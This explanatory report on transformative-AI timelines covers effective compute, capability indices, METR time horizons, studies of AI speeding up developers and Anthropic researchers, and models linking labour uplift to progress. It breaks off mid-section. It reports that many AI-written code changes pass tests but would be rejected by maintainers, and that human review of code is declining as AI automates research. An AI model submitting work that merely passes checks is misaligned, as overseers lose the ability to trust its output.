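# How AI-accelerated research, limits on compute and data, and jumps in capability affect transformative AI timelines

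## What determines when transformative AI arrives?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A timeline is a forecast of when it, or some earlier milestone, will arrive. Careful timelines are probability distributions because many of the inputs are guesses. Much depends on how fast AI systems improve, and three things could change that speed. AI systems could speed up AI research by doing a growing share of it. Shortages of chips, electricity or training data could slow progress. And capabilities could jump as developers train bigger models, so that much of the remaining progress happens at once.

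### What counts as arrival

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and this became the usual definition. Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that was about to make AI risk a priority.

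LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that "transformative AI" refers to effects on the economy, state power and international security, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do. A very capable system that nobody had put to use would not yet have transformed anything. A system with uneven abilities could qualify if it did all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then transformed the world.

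The bar for transformative AI is higher than it sounds. Open Philanthropy found that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives examples of changes that fall far short of the definition, including businesses reorganising around AI and the spread of mass surveillance.

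Transformative AI is also hard to forecast because nobody could name the day it arrived. Forecasters therefore often use narrower milestones with clearer tests. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. An Automated Coder changes one occupation, and its effects might take years to show in the rest of the economy.

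### What makes a model more capable

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. The model's capability depends on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and data. Training compute is the number of calculations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability, and growth in this efficiency is called software progress. Data is the text, images, code and practice problems from which the model learns.

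*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines efficiency as the inverse of the compute required. It gives a simple measure, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026 that time had fallen by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as last year's is worth 10²⁷ FLOP with last year's methods. Because the two quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and this gives the identity on which much of the argument about timelines rests:

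*growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency*

with everything in powers of ten per year. A quantity that triples every year grows by 0.48 powers of ten a year, since 10 to the power 0.48 is about 3.

The identity has no separate term for data. It rests on the unstated assumption that developers have enough good data to use the extra compute. If they don't, each further tenfold increase in compute adds less capability.

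The growth rate of efficiency is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 times a year (0.18 to 1.0 powers of ten). Some cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and others cover all of development. In one estimate, efficiency grows faster for the largest models than for small ones, so no single multiplier would fit both. Forecasters who use figures from opposite ends of this range will get very different dates.

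Suppose, for example, that transformative AI needs six powers of ten more effective compute than today's best models had, and that training compute and efficiency each grow by half a power of ten a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the wait is six years. The six powers of ten are invented for illustration, while the growth rates are round numbers but not unreasonable. *AI scaling*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and hardware, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, or 0.4 powers of ten.

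| Case | Growth of training compute | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effective compute | Distance left | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| AI research doubles the growth of efficiency | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Shortages halve the growth of compute | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6 | 8 |
| A jump removes two powers of ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |

The table includes all three forces. AI systems that do AI research make efficiency grow faster. Shortages of chips, power or money slow the growth of compute, and a shortage of data makes compute less useful. A jump changes either the present level (a new model lands well above the trend) or the distance left (the threshold turns out to be lower than people thought), but not the growth rates. The forces also interfere with one another. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running trials, which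 use experiment compute, the computing power that a laboratory uses to test ideas rather than to do final training runs or serve customers. So a chip shortage can lower both terms of the identity.

Faster researchers do not always produce faster progress. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The pace of progress is how fast overall AI capabilities improve compared with a stated earlier period. A laboratory could have a labour uplift of three while its pace of progress barely changed, if its staff spent the time they saved waiting for experiments to finish.

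### Where this way of thinking came from

The worry that AI could speed up its own development long predates attempts to quantify the effect. In 1965, the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes how observers still disagree about this. Some see AI companies' current use of AI as the start of the process Good described, while others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

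Good was too confident in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it need not if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others helps little. They prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The more popular phrase, "recursive self-improvement", can mean anything from a technology that contributes to its own improvement to one that has automated the whole process.

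In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with that year's algorithms. Cotra used the human brain as the main point of reference and got a distribution that spanned many powers of ten. Cotra then converted this into dates by projecting cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better algorithms, which gave a median around 2050. Those dates are now outdated, but forecasters still use the method of comparing the compute required with rates of growth.

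Cotra assumed growth rates in advance. In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model of takeoff, compute and efficiency grew faster as AI took over more tasks, including tasks in hardware and software research. Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Later models, such as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), also treat the arrival of milestones and the speedup from AI research together.

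### Measuring how far AI has come

Effective compute is an input, and outsiders can no longer measure it well because estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain. Forecasters therefore rely on two measures of what models can do.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) boils many benchmarks down to one score. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and on its own it has a short useful life: early models all score near zero, later ones all score near 100 percent, and at either end it cannot tell a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by fitting a single formula to a whole collection of results:

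*score = σ(α × (C − D))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to tell which benchmarks are harder.

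On the paper's raw scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of about 83 and 93 percent. A benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65 would separate the two models far better, with predicted scores of about 26 and 50 percent.

The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the other measure, the time horizon. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal version of the index called AECI.

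Its main weakness is that it reduces a model's ability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat the formula's predictions on a coding benchmark and fell below them on one that uses images, probably because of what Anthropic trains for. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues more broadly that some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI, and that no single scale of difficulty can fit them. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, which inflates the score.

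The time horizon has the advantage of a unit that everyone understands. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it for METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. It is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length *t*. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to its probability of success *p*:

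*ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)*

At a 50 percent success rate, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. Higher success rates give shorter horizons: with β at 0.7, the 80 percent horizon is about a quarter of the 50 percent one. GPT-4's 50 percent horizon was about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The figure is based on how long tasks take humans, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do a day of anybody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project, and most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also well defined, with success criteria that a computer can check. *Is there a half-life for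 the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, works best on such tasks.

Measurements of AI time horizons also have weaknesses. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid human completion time and used an expert's estimate. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The suite also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable systems precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026,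 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans have a limited effect on a timeline, as long as the trend is sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in these estimates through the whole calculation. A systematic error in them could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which a model reaches a required horizon by about five months.

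Choosing the required horizon is harder. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the same doubling time, that change alone makes the predicted arrival about six months earlier.

The two measures broadly agree. When Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict models' time horizons, the scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The measures are not independent, however, which weakens this evidence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of benchmarks depends on the models available at the time, so an acceleration that appears in both measures could come from a shared flaw in measurement.

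METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some capabilities remains exponential, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so a model's horizon on coding tasks may be a poor guide to how much of a researcher's work it can take over.

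## How much faster do AI tools make AI researchers?

Benchmarks cannot show how much AI helps a working researcher, so several groups have tried to measure this directly. Their estimates range from a 19 percent slowdown to a fourfold gain. The estimates differ partly because the tools of 2026 are far better than those of early 2025, and partly because the groups used "productivity" to mean different things.

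### METR's trials with open-source developers

The most careful study is also the most out of date, since it tested the AI tools of February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks that needed doing on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

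Developers had to list the tasks before the coin flip. This avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done.

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning specialists 38 percent.

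Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later models. The developers knew their code very well, the projects had high quality standards, and only 44 percent of the participants had used Cursor before. The slowdown is now out of date, but the gap of about 40 percentage points between the effect developers believed AI had on their speed and the effect shown by their recorded times still matters, because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

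METR repeated its trial in August 2025, but this time many developers did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), though both intervals include zero.

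METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others from taking part. Some developers ran several agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

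The first trial may have had the same problem, but milder. One developer in the trial held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*).

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate how much selection could have lowered the measured speedup. The overall speedup in METR's data was about 6 percent, and assuming deliberately high values for the missing tasks and developers raised it to about 20 percent. But reweighting cannot account for the people who refused to take part, who probably gained the most from AI tools.

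### Anthropic's figures from the inside

Timelines depend on how much AI tools speed up the staff of AI companies, and the fullest public data on these staff comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

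Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines and ignores their quality. It still puts some limits on what the gain could be. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out the labour uplift that it implies under a standard economic model:

*U = M^β*

*U* is the labour uplift, *M* is the factor by which code output has grown, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with the rest of the job. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

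The formula takes the elasticity of substitution between code and a researcher's other work to be 1. Nobody knows the true value, but it turns out to matter little:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code adds little without more thinking, so researchers spend less of their time coding and would need an enormous speedup per hour to produce eight times as much code. When it is high, they spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. For an output factor near eight, the two effects almost cancel.

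The main weakness of this evidence is that a line of code in 2026 may not be worth as much as a line in 2024. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase in lines of code by that factor leaves about 4.4. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code that is barely useful. Kwa's central guess is an uplift of 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

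Anthropic also tests what its models can do on their own. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The models' results are comparable because the task stayed the same, but the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

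On the most open-ended coding problems that staff brought to it, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May 2026, an increase of 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Automatic grading can overstate success. According to METR's *Notes*, open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. That finding dates from March 2026 and concerns earlier models, so the share may have changed.

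### Why self-reports run high

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic finds large gains plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

One reason for doubt is the misjudgement that METR caught in its first trial. Another is that AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, at one hour apiece. AI then halves the time for a code change. If the engineer keeps the same hours, a day yields four documents and eight code changes. There are now three ways to calculate the gain:

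- The old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent.
- The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50 percent.
- The gain in value lies in between. If value is the square root of documents times code changes, it is 41 percent.

The gap between these measures widens as the speedup grows. If AI makes code changes five times faster, and each used to take five hours, the gain is 67 percent on the old work, 200 percent on the new work and 124 percent in value. People who estimate how long today's work would have taken without AI get the highest figure.

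METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people take on only because AI has made it easy. Such tasks can inflate estimates of the time AI saves, as one of Anthropic's own examples shows. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work, but nobody had been planning to spend that long on it, even though the fixes were useful.

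Anthropic did ask its staff about projects they would have worked on regardless, which should remove some of this effect. METR (2026) suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may still be thinking of their current tasks. In its own survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was 3 times for speed and, across three differently worded questions, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. METR's own staff, who know the 2025 trial best, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

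Using records instead of people's memories still leaves the problem that AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long tasks in 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. These estimates are best read as upper bounds because they cover only tasks that staff gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

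Surveys can also understate what AI can do. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, in which 16 staff judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic had relied on the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which covered anything under 50 percent. Five respondents first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. The survey's title also told staff that it was about a safety threshold. All of this could have made the model look less capable. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but had to rely on other evidence.

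Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a stricter test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose Anthropic had no AI, but its technical staff could do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. If the company would value that situation as much as its present one, AI gives it a labour uplift of four.

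Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would pass the test. His low-confidence guess for Mythos Preview was an uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. The test is harder than it looks because it covers everything that staff do. Making staff faster also helps more than increasing their number by the same factor, so an AI that does the work of three extra colleagues for each employee provides less than a fourfold uplift.

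Greenblatt's guess and Kwa's are less compatible than they look. In Kwa's formula, an uplift of 1.55 corresponds to 2.4 times as much code of the old quality, so more than two-thirds of Anthropic's eightfold output would have to be padding or work of little use. That is possible, but it is a large share to dismiss. The disagreement also affects timelines. If Greenblatt had come to believe the true uplift was fourfold, his median for the Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years away, mostly because he would have concluded that AI was further along than he had thought.

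### Easy improvements and hard ones

Agents also do some research by themselves, and it is easy to overrate what they add. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple if they search for long enough. Agents pick faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is:

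*apples remaining = λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)*

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach. Human effort, *h*, is spending on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and agent effort, *a*, is the same for agents. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so increasing it doesn't help find the apples that agents can't reach.

Suppose agents can reach 40 percent of the apples and find them five times as fast as people for the same money. A small budget gets 25 percent of the apples if it all goes to agents (*a* = 1) and 18 percent if it all goes to people (*h* = 0.2). With five times the budget, people pick 63 percent, while agents pick only 40 percent because that is all they can reach. These numbers are invented, but any short contest of this kind would make the agents look like the better researchers.

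In this model, a new generation of agents brings a burst of progress, which then slows to the rate that people can sustain. Running the same agent a second time adds little. Cunningham and Shetty roughly estimate that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem, including some work that people would eventually have done anyway.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed them all, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two contributions from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 percent, while Muon, a new training method that people devised,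 cut it by 21 percent.

Easy improvements can still be valuable. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, sped up one important piece of the code for training Gemini models by 23 percent. Each generation of agents can also find harder improvements, so evidence from March 2026 is a poor guide to what they can find now. And the model of easy and hard improvements leaves out the help that AI gives to people, which may be the larger contribution. It is mainly useful as a warning about tests like Anthropic's training-speed task, where inefficient code offers many easy improvements.

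### More code, but fewer extra releases

Code is only useful once somebody has checked it, combined it with other code and put it to work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The gains for developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, shrank at almost every stage:

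| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which makes human effort very hard to replace. At that elasticity, Kwa's model would cap labour uplift at about 2.5, no matter how fast coding became. The two studies define the human part of the work differently, so the comparison is only rough.

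The number of new apps also rose, most sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. A larger share of extra research code probably gets used, because much of it only has to run an experiment for the person who asked for it. For an AI lab, the equivalent of a release is a finding that changes how it trains its next model, and no public study counts such findings.

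Developers inside a company seem to keep more of the gain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3 by April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Comparing developers with colleagues who were not using AI in the same month gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46.

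The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer codebases, but by only a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. That fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. He and colleagues consider the firm an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limits on how much developers could use it, and treat their result as an upper bound for the industry.

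### What is left for people

Anthropic sees research judgement as the remaining human advantage, which includes deciding what to work on, which results to believe and when to give up on an approach. Its most direct test of that judgement used 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken a detour. Models received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A copy of Claude that was told how the session ended then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51 percent of comparisons and Mythos Preview's better in 64 percent.

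Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If both rates held for Mythos Preview, it would choose better than the researcher overall only if more than two-thirds of decisions left room for improvement. The test shows that models are improving at this sort of choice and could already be useful as a second opinion, but not that they choose better than researchers in ordinary work.

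In April 2026, Anthropic had a team of AI agents study how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open question in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

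Anthropic argues that AI can speed up research a great deal even if it lacks good judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems right as long as people can check the results fast enough, but Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. The newest evidence is less informative about work that is hard to grade. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress had sped up, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

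People still judge results, but they do less of it than before. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same pattern in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. Among organisations with heavily automated work, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

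People may be reviewing code less because they trust it more, or because they no longer have time to read it. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. This is mildly reassuring, though developers undo only the mistakes that somebody notices.

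## How much does faster research labour speed up AI progress when computing power is limited?

If AI made everyone at a laboratory work ten times as fast, AI progress there would probably be two to three times as fast. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on chips that are no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest into final training runs. Progress also depends on bigger training runs, which need more chips, and faster researchers don't make those chips arrive sooner.

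### From labour uplift to overall progress

The simplest model of this is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for output that depends on two inputs:

*S = U^a × E^(1−a)*

*S* is the pace of software progress, *U* is the labour uplift and *E* is experiment compute. Each is a multiple of what it would have been without AI, so a value of 1 means no change. The exponent *a* is an elasticity, so one percent more labour raises the pace by about *a* percent. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Faster researchers raise *U* but leave *E* at 1, and the formula becomes *S = U^a*.

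The overall pace also depends on training compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally provides a share *s* of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing as before. The overall pace *P* is then:

*P = s × S + (1 − s)*

If labour and experiment compute matter equally (*a* = 0.5) and software provides half of normal progress (*s* = 0.5), a tenfold uplift in research labour makes software progress about 3.2 (√10) times as fast and overall progress about 2.1 times as fast.

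Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards through this chain from METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the estimate, asks how much faster Anthropic's staff must have become if AI caused the doubling.

Setting *P* to 2 gives *S* = 1 + 1/*s*. Software progress must have become three times as fast if it normally provides half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it provides two-thirds. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

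Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so the required labour uplift *U* is the square of *S*, or between 4 and 9.

That would be enough to start the faster pace but not to sustain it, because researchers find the easier ideas first. Before AI helped much, hiring and growth in compute offset the rising difficulty. A laboratory that moves faster uses up the easier ideas faster, while its human workforce still grows at the old rate, so AI has to make up a growing shortfall. Cotra allows for this by raising the estimate to about 10, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

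A rough calculation shows that the allowance is reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both normally triple every year, so an extra year of software progress makes further progress three times as hard. After five months at twice the normal pace, a laboratory is five months further along than it would have been, and it needs 3^(5/12), or about 1.6, times the effort to maintain that pace. Since compute is fixed, that takes 2.5 times the labour, which raises the required uplift from 4 to 10. After a full year, the required uplift would be 36.

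Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate, but such self-reports have been too high before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI gives a smaller speedup, a factor of 1.7 in overall progress. By Cotra's method, that would still require a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6, before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

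### How much labour counts for

The answer depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured well. In the essay for Redwood Research that proposed a stricter test of uplift, Ryan Greenblatt used an exponent of 0.55 and assumed that software provides two-thirds of progress. A fourfold uplift then makes software progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3. Greenblatt considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and they give very different answers:

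| Exponent on labour (*a*) | Uplift needed for software at 2 times its normal pace | At 2.5 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

In early 2026 Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times what it was then seeing. Its staff were reporting a factor of 4, which implies an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt thought that was far too high, and estimated that the AI Futures Project's model would put the figure at about 8. But the table gives 39 for an exponent of 0.3 and software at half of progress, so Anthropic's figure was not absurd. It is harder to defend now, because if AI caused most of the doubling that METR found, the uplift would already have to be 40, more than three times what the staff now report.

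Company budgets offer another way to estimate *a*. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, that puts *a* at about one third and the uplift needed for a doubling at between 16 and 27. But AI companies may be far from the cheapest mix of inputs, because they have had to hire and build very quickly. Their budgets also now count some research labour as computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI models that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. A chip that runs a coding agent can't run an experiment at the same time, so the assumption that AI raises *U* without reducing *E* is a little optimistic.

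Some models leave out one of the inputs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so *a* is zero and faster researchers make no difference. Simple models of runaway software progress often assume that labour is the only input. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that such a model overstates the case for runaway progress if progress depends on experiments whose compute needs fall little as software improves.

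### When compute sets a ceiling

The Cobb-Douglas form has no upper limit. With *a* at 0.5, a millionfold labour uplift would make software progress a thousand times as fast on the same chips, which is hard to believe. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function allows for a limit:

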